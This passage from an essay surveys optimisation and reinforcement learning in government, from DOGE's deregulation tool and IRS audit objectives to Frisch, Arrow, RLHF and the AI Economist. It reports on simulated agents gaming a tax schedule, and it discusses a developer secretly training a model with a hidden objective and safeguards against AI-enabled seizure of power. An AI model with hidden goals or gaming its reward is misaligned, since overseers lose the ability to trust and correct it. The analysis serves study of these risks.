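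These mechanisms are plausible, but they are predictions. Governments have rebuilt lost skills before, and they could train economists again. But that would take years, and the government would probably want to start during a crisis that the machine had caused or couldn't handle.

### Whose agenda

*AI in Government*, a 2025 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, argues that AI adopted by a government serves the aims of the people who adopt it. This is the most immediate risk, and it requires neither advanced AI nor the loss of human skills. The essay's main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk unofficially led at the start of President Trump's second term. DOGE introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" and intended to use it to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Politicians in Ohio,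 Virginia and Congress proposed similar large-scale revisions. Schneier and Sanders think AI would suit nonpartisan work like Ireland's tidying of its old laws, which was done by people. But the American proponents openly wanted deregulation, so the AI would be "an agent of human proponents with a partisan agenda".

Elected politicians often have partisan agendas, and voters may have chosen them for that reason. But rewarding the DOGE tool for removing rules would put the president's goal above Congress's, although on one reading the tool only delegates the means to a goal set by an elected president. Congress passed the laws under which agencies wrote many of those rules, and it may have wanted cleaner air as well as lower business costs. Speed adds to the problem by leaving people who object less time to organise. If a lawyer needed one day to review each rule, 400 lawyers would take a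 year to review 100,000 rules.

The essay is an opinion piece and openly critical of DOGE, but it has a firmer basis than a forecast because it describes what officials planned and what they had already done. It also reports that DOGE's automation had few successes and saved little money. The American case is therefore stronger evidence that a government tried to use AI for its own ends than that AI gave it new power.

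Schneier and Sanders still see a place for AI in government. They think it could speed up disability claims, for example, where about 30,000 Americans a year die while waiting for a decision. Similarly, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) that algorithmic power, which he finds mostly in online platforms, can be legitimate if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to people with the authority to use it. A government might meet all three conditions when it installs a system, then fail them after the next election while the system is still in place.

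### Safeguards and how they could fail

Besides lawful refusal and compulsory logs, the critics propose several ways to keep control from passing to one person or away from people altogether:

| Safeguard | Who proposes it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No one person commands many autonomous weapons, and large operations need several approvals | Davidson and colleagues | A leader can fill the approving posts with allies |
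| The army buys AI from several suppliers | Davidson and colleagues | The suppliers may all rely on one developer's model |
| Autonomous weapons may not fire on citizens at home | Davidson and colleagues | It leaves surveillance and selective prosecution untouched |
| Legislators, auditors and other parties get access to the same advanced AI | Davidson and colleagues | Sharing tools for weapons or hacking creates other dangers |
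| Humans must oversee critical decisions | Kulveit and colleagues | The more this costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it |
| Independent inspectors enforce rules backed by law | Schneier on Security | A government can dismiss them, as the Trump administration did |

Some dangers would get past most of these measures. A developer could secretly train a system to favour one person, and ordinary testing might not reveal it. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams with access to its training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. An army that buys a finished product may also lack access to the training data, and so may miss a hidden objective.

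Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly "stopgaps", because countries that adopt them give up wealth and power to countries that don't. Forethought also takes that loss seriously, and prefers safeguards that do little to slow AI adoption. Davidson and colleagues are more hopeful. They accept that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but think some leaders would try to seize power only if they found it easy. A government also can't rewrite its contract with an AI company alone, so terms that forbid certain uses may outlast a change of president.

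How well rules protect democratic control depends largely on who adopts them and when. Forethought says that in the United States only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the executive could withdraw it at any time. Congress could put limits into the defence bill that it must pass every year. Politicians of all parties have a reason to support such limits while none of them knows who will control the systems, but a party that expects to control them will have less reason.

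## Can a political goal be written as a reward?

Anyone who controls an RL system must give it a number to maximise. Lindblom doubted that people could produce such a number for a political goal before comparing actual policies, but Sætra's and Hanson's proposals work only if they can. Economists were already trying to express political goals as numbers in the mid-twentieth century. Two of them, Jan Tinbergen and Ragnar Frisch, shared the first Nobel prize in economics in 1969.

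### Targets and instruments

Tinbergen directed the Dutch government's Central Planning Bureau after the Second World War and set out his method in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). In this method, politicians choose targets, such as a level of unemployment. Economists then use a model to work out how the government would need to set its instruments, such as public spending, to reach those targets.

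Suppose each extra billion of public spending lowers unemployment by 0.2 points and worsens the trade balance by 0.3 billion. Each 1% devaluation of the currency lowers unemployment by 0.1 points and improves the trade balance by 0.4 billion. If the government wants unemployment 1 point lower and the trade balance 1.8 billion better, its economists look for the spending $g$ and the devaluation $d$ that satisfy

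$$0.2g + 0.1d = 1, \qquad -0.3g + 0.4d = 1.8.$$

The answer is 2 billion in extra spending and a 6% devaluation. Nobody had to say how much unemployment matters compared with trade, because the government could meet all its targets. By Tinbergen's rule, meeting every target generally requires at least as many independent instruments as there are targets.

If a treaty fixes the exchange rate, the government can adjust only its spending. It can reach its unemployment target by spending 5 billion, but the trade balance then worsens by 1.5 billion. Somebody has to decide how much worse the trade balance may get for each point cut from unemployment, and a reward consists largely of such weights. Most governments have more aims than instruments, so Tinbergen's method only postpones the need to choose these weights.

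### Frisch's interviews

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wanted to learn from politicians themselves how much of one goal they would give up for another. He guessed a politician's priorities from speeches and party programmes, then asked which of two hypothetical situations the politician preferred. He varied the numbers until the politician found it hard to choose, and used the answers to fit a "preference function", which gave every state of the economy a score.

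Imagine a finance minister who would like unemployment $u$ and inflation $p$ both to be 2%. A simple function of the kind Frisch used penalises the square of each miss:

$$L = w\,(u-2)^2 + (p-2)^2.$$

The interviewer needs to find the weight $w$. Suppose the minister says she would accept a rise in inflation from 2% to at most 5% to get unemployment down from 4% to 3%. The two situations must have the same penalty, so $4w = w + 9$ and $w = 3$. The function can then be used to predict her other answers. For instance, she should accept inflation of at most about 3.7% to get unemployment down from 3% to 2%. The interviewer can check this by asking her, and if she says 6%, the function is wrong.

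Frisch's method partly answers Lindblom, who had pointed out that the importance of one aim depends on how far a government has achieved the others. A curved preference function allows for this, since the minister will accept less extra inflation to cut unemployment by a second percentage point than by the first. Frisch didn't expect to get the function right at once. In his Nobel lecture he described a conversation in which the expert calculates the best policy, the politicians say it isn't what they wanted, and the expert revises the function and recalculates. Eventually the politicians accept the result, or the expert has to tell them politely that they can't have everything they insist on. He hoped that parliaments would spend most of their time debating the preference function and much less debating individual measures.

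Frisch tried his interviews on a small scale in Norway and designed large planning models to go with them, but Norwegian governments never set policy by maximising a preference function. Their planners came to rely on the MODIS model to calculate the consequences of proposed measures, and ministers decided whether they liked the results. This was probably in part because politicians had little to gain from answering Frisch's questions. A minister who says on the record that they would accept three more points of inflation to cut unemployment by one point gives the opposition a statement to use against them. Ministers can also agree on a budget without agreeing on how much of one goal they would give up for another, much as American liberals and conservatives agreed on old-age insurance.

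Monetary economists still use something like Frisch's function. They often describe a central bank as minimising a weighted sum of squared deviations of inflation and output from target. Central banks suit this approach unusually well because they have few aims and a legal mandate that names them. RL researchers have been less cautious than Frisch. Rawat observes that economists put much of their effort into estimating the objective, while engineers typically take it as given and work on how to achieve it.

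### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Frisch's minister had her own preferences to report, but a parliament may have no consistent preferences. Suppose three parties of equal size are deciding how to spend a surplus. One ranks jobs first, then health, then roads. Another ranks health first, then roads, then jobs, and the third ranks roads first, then jobs, then health. A majority then prefers jobs to health, health to roads, and roads to jobs. No reward function can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to give jobs both a higher and a lower number than roads.

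Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for society while meeting three conditions. The rule must follow any preference that everybody shares, and it must order any two options using only people's rankings of those two. It also must not copy the same person's ranking in every case.

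So no formula can derive "the will of the people" from rankings alone without such defects. A council can still agree on a goal and write it down, because the theorem concerns rules that must work for all possible disagreements. If every voter has a favourite tax rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it, majority voting gives a consistent answer. The theorem also doesn't apply to formulas that use the strength of people's preferences, such as the power mean in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's social MDP. But these formulas require comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which may be harder to defend than any of Arrow's conditions.

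The theorem applies to parliaments as much as to machines, so it isn't a reason to exclude machines. But a parliament whose majority preferences are circular can still negotiate one budget this year and a different one next year. With an RL system, someone has to resolve the circular preferences before the system starts, and whoever does that is making the decision.

### Three ways to count a job

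A council's goal may have several readings even when all its members agree on it. Suppose the council wants to "get people into work" and pays for a training programme with 1,000 places. In group A, 60% of people find work without the programme and 65% find it with the programme, in jobs that pay 50,000 a year. In group B, 15% find work without it and 30% with it, in jobs that pay 15,000 a year.

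| What the reward counts | All places to group A | All places to group B | Group chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in work | 650 | 300 | A |
| Extra people in work | 50 | 150 | B |
| Extra earnings per year | 2.5 million | 2.25 million | A |

All three are fair readings of what the council said. The number of participants in work is the easiest to measure, because the office can check which people on its list have jobs. Using it as the reward is also the most wasteful choice, since 600 of the 650 would have found work anyway. The other two measures require an estimate of what would have happened without the programme, which usually means leaving some people out of the programme for comparison, as ARMMAN did in India.

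Group A scores only slightly higher on the earnings measure, and group B would score higher if the jobs in group A paid less than 45,000. However small the gap, the system would give all 1,000 places to the higher-scoring group, because each extra place in a group adds the same amount to the reward. A council that wanted to give some places to each group would have to specify that, for example by reserving places or by giving less weight to extra earnings for people who already earn a lot.

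The table illustrates the benefit that Mökander and Schroeder saw in written goals, since a caseworker would have chosen one of the three readings without telling anybody. But a council that looked at the table would choose between groups A and B, then pick the reward that leads to the group it prefers.

A government could instead try to put everything it cares about into one number. In *The Human Utility Factor*, Kandasamy (2026) multiplies together scores for people's agency, their wellbeing and economic stability, and proposes that governments use the product to regulate automation. RL agents pursuing this measure in a simulated economy found a high-scoring solution with a lot of automation and little redistribution. This defeated the purpose of the measure, so Kandasamy concludes that governments must enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately. The paper is a single-author preprint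 about simulated agents, so it provides little evidence about real economies. But Frisch would have recognized how the designer discovered what the formula had left out, by looking at the policy it led to.

### What the tax office looks for

The best real-world evidence that this choice matters comes from the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for the tax year 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods. They used these probabilities in two ways to get a lower and an upper limit for the gap in audit rates, and checked the method against North Carolina records in which people had stated their race. They found that the IRS audited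 Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a tax benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes. Most of these audits were chosen by software that used prediction rather than RL but still needed a quantity to look for. According to public documents, the main programme was designed to find people who claimed credits they weren't entitled to. Such claims are only part of what taxpayers misreport, since some people also hide income.

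To see how much this mattered, Elzayn and colleagues used audits that the IRS had carried out on randomly chosen taxpayers. These showed what each person really owed, so the team could simulate different selection rules and see whom each would have picked. They trained one model to predict wrongly claimed credits and another to predict all underreported tax, then had each choose the same share of claimants as the IRS did, about 1.45%:

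| How claimants were chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the IRS, for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not comparable |
| Highest predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Highest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

Changing the objective from finding wrongly claimed credits to finding the most missing tax reversed the disparity. Better prediction alone would not have done so, because a hypothetical system that identified every wrongly claimed credit would still have audited Black claimants at nearly twice the rate of others. The two objectives direct audits to different errors. Wrongly claimed credits usually involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, and these errors were more common on returns from Black claimants. The largest sums of missing tax came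 from people who had hidden so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

The objective doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups. The actual gap was larger than perfect targeting of wrong claims would have produced, which suggests that prediction errors were also uneven across the groups. The details of the IRS's model are confidential, so the simulated version can only approximate it, although it closely reproduced the real disparity.

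The IRS had a reason for choosing its objective. The White House budget office had designated these credits as a high priority because so much of the money went to people who weren't entitled to it. Audits of business income also take more work, and cost the agency about $370 each, compared with $23 for audits of other claimants. Switching the objective to total underreporting would raise the share of audits that involve substantial business income from 3% to 93%, which would raise the average cost of an audit from about $33 to $345.

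Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the extra money would far exceed the extra cost, because each audit would find about $4,200 more. That is right if the number of audits stays the same. If Congress fixes the budget for examiners instead, the money for 1,000 audits of the old kind would pay for only 97 of the new kind. At the averages in the table, those 97 would find about $1 million, compared with $6 million from the 1,000. The true difference would be smaller, because the agency would start with the most promising returns. Still, the goal "find the most missing tax" can favour either rule, depending on whether the limit is on the number of audits or on examiners' hours.

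Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, said that from October 2023 the agency would substantially reduce audits by post of people claiming these credits. The Senate Finance Committee's *Readout of Briefing with IRS Commissioner Werfel* says he confirmed the disparity and said the agency had begun to change its selection algorithms. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates* reports that he later said the agency had cut these audits dramatically and changed the criteria for choosing them. Fewer audits of this credit would narrow the overall gap even if the software's objective stayed the same, so these statements don't establish that the IRS has changed that objective.

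### Paying for an accurate estimate

The IRS also uses random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide. These audits find less money than targeted ones and bother many honest people. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the agency to see whether a bandit algorithm could choose one set of audits that would both find unpaid tax and support the national estimate.

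The method predicts how much each tax return understates the tax owed and groups the returns by predicted amount. It then draws groups at random, favouring those with high predictions, and picks a return at random within each group drawn. Weighting the results gives an estimate of the national figure, as it did for infections at Greece's borders.

The team tested this on records of random audits from 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year the system chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and had to wait a year for the results. The table gives the tax found over the whole period and the quality of the national estimate:

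| Method | Underreported tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Always the highest prediction | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| New method, tuned for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| New method, tuned for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

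Always auditing the most suspicious returns gave a steady estimate that was wrong by about a sixth. The new method was right on average and found almost as much money. The differences in revenue between the three targeted methods are too small to separate from chance. But the new method's estimate varied about twice as much as the one from random audits. The IRS then put the annual tax gap at $441 billion, so a spread of 31% is about $137 billion. A real programme would audit many more than 600 returns, so its estimate would vary less, but the trade-off would remain.

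Someone therefore has to decide how much accuracy is worth. In their earlier survey, Henderson and colleagues wrote the problem in two ways. In one, the system minimises lost revenue plus the error in the estimate multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ is another of Frisch's rates of exchange. In the other, it collects as much revenue as it can while keeping the error below a limit, which is closer to one of Tinbergen's targets. The limit is easier to specify because it can come from federal guidance on accuracy, whereas no law sets the value of a percentage point of accuracy in dollars of revenue.

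The choice of method also changed who faced an audit. The methods that found more money tended to choose people with higher incomes. One of them explored by favouring returns whose outcome was uncertain. Its predictions were least reliable for people on high incomes, so it audited them even more often, without finding more tax. Adding exploration for statistical reasons may therefore shift the burden of audits from one income group to another.

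Henderson and colleagues reported that the IRS was using results from this and related research in its selection methods. The agency had first piloted AI to choose its research audits in the 2019 filing season, according to FedScoop. MeriTalk's *IRS Must Document Key Components in AI Tax Gap Pilot* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the IRS hadn't finished documenting key components of those models. Congress can hardly debate what an agency's models should be designed to find if the agency hasn't recorded how they work. The IRS agreed with all six of the GAO's recommendations. By March 2026 the GAO counted 126 uses of AI at the agency, up from 10 in August 2022, although 61% were still in development, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*.

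### Learning the goal from votes

Perhaps a machine can learn the goal from people's choices, so that nobody needs to write it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tried this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Participants played an online game in groups of four. They started with unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew and was then paid out according to a set of rules.

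The rules make a large difference. Take a simpler game with two players. Ann has 10 and puts in 5, Ben has 2 and puts in both, and the fund of 7 grows by 60% to 11.2:

| Rule for sharing the fund | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to what each put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Equally | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| In proportion to the share of their money each put in | 3.7 | 7.5 |

The researchers used RL to train a system to design its own rule. Its reward was votes, at first from simulated players modelled on how people had behaved in the game. Real people then played under the machine's rule and under one that people had designed, and voted for the one they preferred. The machine's rule won majorities against the standard alternatives. It reduced the initial inequality by paying people according to the share of their money they contributed, and it gave little to those who contributed only a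 small share.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that a machine can find a policy people like without being given a definition of fairness. But the players were paid volunteers recruited online, not a sample of any electorate. They experienced both rules within an hour, with small sums at stake, whereas voters live under one tax system at a time and learn its effects slowly, if at all. The researchers also chose majority voting as the reward, and a majority may vote to take from a minority. The team said it was proposing a research method and did not support government by AI.

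In *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting*, Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras (2025) used real elections in which residents of Aarau in Switzerland and Toulouse in France voted on how to spend part of the city budget. They replaced the voters with up to 1,703 learning agents, each rewarded when a project it supported won and matched issues it cared about. The agents shifted their votes towards cheaper projects, and more of them got something they wanted. The researchers conclude that giving up expensive projects is a way to reach a fair compromise.

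That result depends heavily on a formula the researchers wrote. An agent's reward rises with the logarithm of a project's cost, so winning a 10,000-franc project instead of an otherwise similar 50,000-franc one reduces the reward by only 15%. If the reward had risen in proportion to the cost, the reduction would have been 80%. Residents of Aarau might value a herb garden almost as much as a new playground, or far less, and the researchers couldn't derive that part of the reward from the real votes.

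### Turning a sentence into a reward

An official can specify a reward more quickly by typing what she wants into a language model. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks in Public Health*, using data from ARMMAN's calls to mothers. An official might ask it to give priority to older mothers. The language model writes a reward function as computer code, and a simulator calculates who would get calls under it. The model then uses a summary of the results to revise its code, which automates part of Frisch's conversation with his politicians.

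In simulations, the resulting rewards shifted calls towards the groups named in the requests. The researchers knew which groups they meant, so the experiment tested whether a language model could translate a clear request into a reward, but not what happens when a request has several fair readings. A model told to "get people into work" would have to choose one of the three readings in the job programme, and an official who saw only a list of participants might never learn that a choice had been made. The experiment also involved no voters or mothers who could say whether they agreed with the priorities.

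*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem. It points out that a reward written to help one group can take calls away from another, and that when a language model makes this trade-off, nobody can inspect how. In the paper's method, the language model only proposes rewards. A separate program simulates each one and picks the best according to a welfare formula. This makes the choice visible, which is a clear improvement, but the user has to choose the formula. A health worker who can easily say "older mothers first" may find it much harder to say how much worse off younger mothers should be allowed to become.

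### Whose answers count

Companies that train language models face a version of Arrow's problem because the people who judge their models' answers disagree. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns people's comparisons into a score for each answer and trains the model to score highly. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that, without further adjustments, RLHF amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

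The Borda count breaks one of Arrow's conditions, and this could change a city's decisions. Suppose three members of a committee on homelessness prefer rent subsidies to hostels and two prefer hostels, so subsidies win. Somebody then adds hostels with a curfew to the list. All five members think these are worse than ordinary hostels, but the two who favour hostels still prefer them to subsidies. Ordinary hostels now win, with seven points to six for subsidies. Adding an option that was nobody's first choice has changed the result, so whoever writes the list has considerable power.

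Kim and colleagues address a different weakness: if 51% of people prefer one option and 49% another, the system chooses the majority's option every time. They propose a method that gives each group's favourite at least some share of the choices, related to the group's size, and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. They tested it on recommendation tasks and language models. Proportional choice makes sense for those uses and could suit a parks budget that a city spends a little at a time, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to have a death penalty.

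Asking people is also expensive, so developers increasingly use AI systems to predict what people would say. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines whose real answers to collect when the number is limited. Its method prioritises people whose answers the AI predicts badly and any group that the designers mark as important. With real labels for a fifth of the comparisons, it closed 75–86% of the accuracy gap between training on AI predictions alone and training on the correct labels throughout.

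The second kind of priority would cause trouble in politics. In one setting, the designers gave a tenth of the population double weight, so this tenth had 18% of the total. That may be reasonable for a teaching assistant aimed at certain pupils, but in an election it would mean giving some citizens two votes. Ding and colleagues trained and tested the final models on synthetic characters, not real people. Other tests used survey questions, but only to study the choice of whom to ask. The research shows that designers can control whose preferences a system learns, but it doesn't settle who should have that control.

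### What would settle the question

A government could test Frisch's and Lindblom's differing predictions. Several teams could each write a reward for the same goal, taken from an actual law, without consulting one another. Each team would then train a system on its reward in the same simulator. If the systems mostly chose the same actions, the exact wording of the reward would matter little for that goal, and supporters could reasonably go ahead. In the job programme, however, the systems would choose different groups.

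The legislators who wrote the law could then look at the recommended actions and ask for changes, as Frisch imagined. If he was right, they should need fewer revisions each round and eventually accept a reward that they still endorse a year later, when prices have changed and new options have appeared. If Lindblom was right, they would raise new objections whenever the options changed. The test would need legislators from opposing parties and a representative sample of citizens that included people who lost under the recommended policy. None of the experiments so far included both groups.

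Tax audits would be a good place to start, because researchers can use the IRS's random audits to simulate an objective on past returns without experimenting on anyone. A congressional committee could see how much money each objective would recover and which taxpayers would be audited, then choose one and publish its reasons. A running record of changes to the objective, such as the proposed Reward Reports, would show whether the choice lasted. If members chose an objective before seeing who would be audited and kept to it afterwards, that would be good evidence that politicians can settle on goals before means. If they changed their minds after seeing which groups would be audited, they would have been choosing means from the start.

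## Does optimisation work on people who react to it?

Suppose a congressional committee chooses an objective for tax audits and publishes its reasons, which taxpayers can also read. If the agency starts to look for hidden business income, some business owners will rearrange their affairs, and the old returns the software learned from will describe them less well. People change what they do when a government changes its rules, unlike steel, which rusts at the same rate whichever maintenance rule a city adopts. Economists were arguing about what this means for optimisation long before anyone suggested using RL in government.

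### Two objections from the 1970s

Planners like Tinbergen and Frisch used models fitted to past data. The American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such models can't predict what a new policy will do. The patterns in the data partly reflect what people expected under the old policy, so changing the policy can change the patterns.

Suppose a government has cut the sales tax on cars three times in thirty years, always without warning, and sales rose by 10% each time. A planner who trusts that figure adopts a rule to cut the tax whenever sales fall. Once buyers know the rule, they stop buying as soon as sales begin to slip, because they expect cars to get cheaper. The rule makes slumps deeper, even though the 10% figure correctly described the past. An RL system trained on the old records would make the same mistake.

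Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott raised a harder problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), because it arises even when everyone agrees on the goal and the government predicts people's reactions correctly. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. Some invented figures show the problem. Building there instead of elsewhere would save the owners 30 million, floods would do 100 million of damage to the houses, and a flood wall would cost 60 million. The government announces that it will never build a wall. If people believe this, they build elsewhere. But once the houses exist, the government does better to break its promise and spend 60 million on a wall than to accept 100 million of damage. People can work this out in advance, so they build on the flood plain, and the country spends 60 million on a wall to save them 30 million.

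A government can take the best available action at every step and still do worse than if it had committed to a policy in advance, because people act on what they expect it to do. The usual methods for solving an MDP also pick the best action from the current state onwards. This does no harm when a city maintains a bridge, because the bridge doesn't react to what the city might do later. Kydland and Prescott described economic planning as "a game against rational economic agents" and concluded that control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal, could not be made to work for it.

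A machine might have one advantage here, because it would follow a fixed, published decision rule that a minister would be tempted to break. But people would believe the rule would last only if they thought the government couldn't retrain the machine or switch it off after the houses were built. The human override that Sætra requires for safety would make the rule less credible.

Meanwhile, British politicians were asking whether the Treasury should use the methods that Kydland and Prescott rejected. The Committee on Policy Optimisation, chaired by the economist James Ball, reported in 1978 on optimal control, a method that engineers use to calculate the best sequence of adjustments to a system such as a rocket. The committee concluded that the Treasury could apply the method to its economic model and would benefit from using it as an aid to analysis. It did not recommend letting the calculations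 replace judgement, since the results could be no better than the model and the stated objectives. The more cautious supporters of RL would give it a similarly modest role today.

### An economy of trained taxpayers

Supporters of RL can reply to Lucas by letting the simulated people learn as well. Researchers at the software company Salesforce made the best-known attempt, the AI Economist. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) state that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its taxpayers adapt to every change in tax.

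The taxpayers are four or ten simulated workers on a small grid. They gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the worker's skill. Work lowers a worker's utility, and each extra coin adds less to it if the worker already has many. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of every year, a tax-setter chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and shares it equally among the workers.

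The workers and the tax-setter all learn by RL, with different rewards. A worker's reward is the change in its own welfare. The tax-setter's reward, in the version that the researchers discuss most, is the change in equality times productivity:

$$\left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\right)\times\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i.$$

Here $C_i$ is the number of coins that worker $i$ has and $N$ is the number of workers. The fraction in front of the Gini index makes equality 0 when one worker has everything. Suppose four workers end with 100, 100, 200 and 600 coins. The Gini index is 0.4, equality is 0.47, and the score is 467. If higher taxes discourage work and the workers end with 175, 175, 225 and 325 coins instead, the total falls by a tenth, but equality rises to 0.81 and the score rises to 733. Under this formula, a 10% loss of income improves the score whenever equality rises by more than about 11%.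 That trade-off is a political choice of the kind Frisch wanted politicians to make.

Training is unstable when the workers and the tax-setter both learn, because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. If taxes are high while the workers are still learning, working makes them worse off and they may stop trying. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in a penalty for effort, then phased in taxes, and exposed the workers to many random tax schedules before the tax-setter began to optimise. Training covered millions of simulated tax years, so these workers had far more experience of tax reform than any real taxpayer.

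### The comparison with Saez

The main benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, who worked out in 2001 how a government should set tax rates in a simpler economy where everybody makes one decision. The best rate at a given income is

$$\tau=\frac{1-g}{1-g+\alpha e}.$$

Here $g$ is the value society places on an extra coin for people above that income, and $\alpha$ depends on the distribution of incomes and is larger when few people earn much more than that income. The elasticity $e$ measures people's reaction as the percentage by which their income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%. The best rate is lower when they react more strongly.

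In an economy as simple as Saez's formula assumes, the AI Economist found nearly the same tax rates as the formula. It did better than the formula in the trading economy, for a reason that bears on Lucas's argument. Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity from simulated taxes and incomes in the usual way and got about 0.87, but the formula gave the best results with an elasticity of about 3. With $g$ at 0.2 and $\alpha$ at 2, an elasticity of 0.87 implies a tax rate of 31%, while an elasticity of 3 implies 12%. The usual estimate missed the effects that workers have on each other. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the poorest workers earned less although they paid none of that tax.

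For the comparison, the researchers gave the Saez formula its best-performing elasticity, which makes the test fairer. An earlier version of the research, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, also had people play the game for money. The table gives the result of the machine's taxes compared with those from the Saez formula:

| Who did the work | Equality times productivity | Welfare weighted towards the poor |
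|---|---|---|
| Four simulated workers, 2022 | 12% higher | 8% higher |
| Ten simulated workers, 2022 | 8.6% higher | 2% higher |
| Groups of four people, 2020 | About the same | Higher |

When tested with people, the machine lost most of its advantage over Saez on the measure that the researchers had emphasised. The 2020 version had reported a 16% gain with simulated workers. The machine's tax schedule still beat having no tax, and it worked with people without retraining, which is a real achievement for a policy learned in a simple simulation. But the researchers had to switch off trading, the source of much of the machine's advantage in the simulation, because they couldn't design an interface that people found usable. They also divided the income brackets by three because people produced less than the simulated workers.

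People behaved in ways that the simulated workers never learned, such as trapping each other in corners and blocking access to wood. The researchers discarded 14 of 125 rounds because total income fell below a cutoff, and attributed the low totals to bad connections or inactive players. That may be right, but total income is also half of the score, so dropping low-income rounds could favour a tax that discouraged work. The players earned about $20 an hour and played for roughly half an hour, whereas real taxpayers have years to adapt and can hire accountants.

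### How the simulated workers gamed the tax

Simulated workers with high incomes learned to avoid tax without being programmed to. They earned a lot in some years and very little in others, because the schedules taxed part of a very high income at a low rate. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 in each of two years pays 80 in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50. This was avoidance rather than evasion, because the workers couldn't hide income. They didn't shift their income this way under the American federal schedule, where rates rise with income.

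Zheng and colleagues count this in favour of their method, since the gaming would have been hard to predict from theory alone and the machine's taxes still raised the most revenue. That is a fair point, because a simulator that reveals a loophole before parliament passes a law would be valuable even if it never set a tax rate. But the simulator can reveal only the loopholes that its designers left open. The simulated workers could not emigrate, set up a company, lobby for an exemption or vote the tax-setter out of office.

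The best schedule also changed when the workers' access to wood was altered, and the researchers had no intuitive explanation for the rates the machine chose. A government would therefore have to describe its economy accurately before it could trust the schedule, and would have trouble explaining it. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy, and Salesforce's follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), does not endorse its learned policies for policymaking either.

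### Later simulations

Researchers have since built economic models that include saving and public debt, which the AI Economist left out, but the simulated households still do whatever maximises a formula. In TaxAI, households decide how much to work, spend and save while a government learns what taxes to set on income, wealth and consumption. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds a basic income to TaxAI. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) uses several governments, each of which sets taxes for its own group and keeps them fixed for a while as households go on adjusting.

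Language models offer another way to simulate people. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) points out that statistical models extrapolate poorly to policies that nobody has tried. In older simulations, someone has to write down how each person decides. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, so it might produce realistic behaviour under untried policies without those written rules.

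The clearest test of this idea on taxes comes from Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*. They had a small language model play 100 workers, with incomes drawn from American census data. Each worker had a short biography and chose how many hours to work each simulated day. Another copy of the model set taxes and was told how welfare changed. In the main results, a tax schedule tuned by Saez's approach raised welfare by 114% over the current American rates, while the language model's schedule raised it by 93%, although the paper's summary claims an improvement over Saez. The tuned schedule started from the language model's solution, so some of its gain is due to the model.

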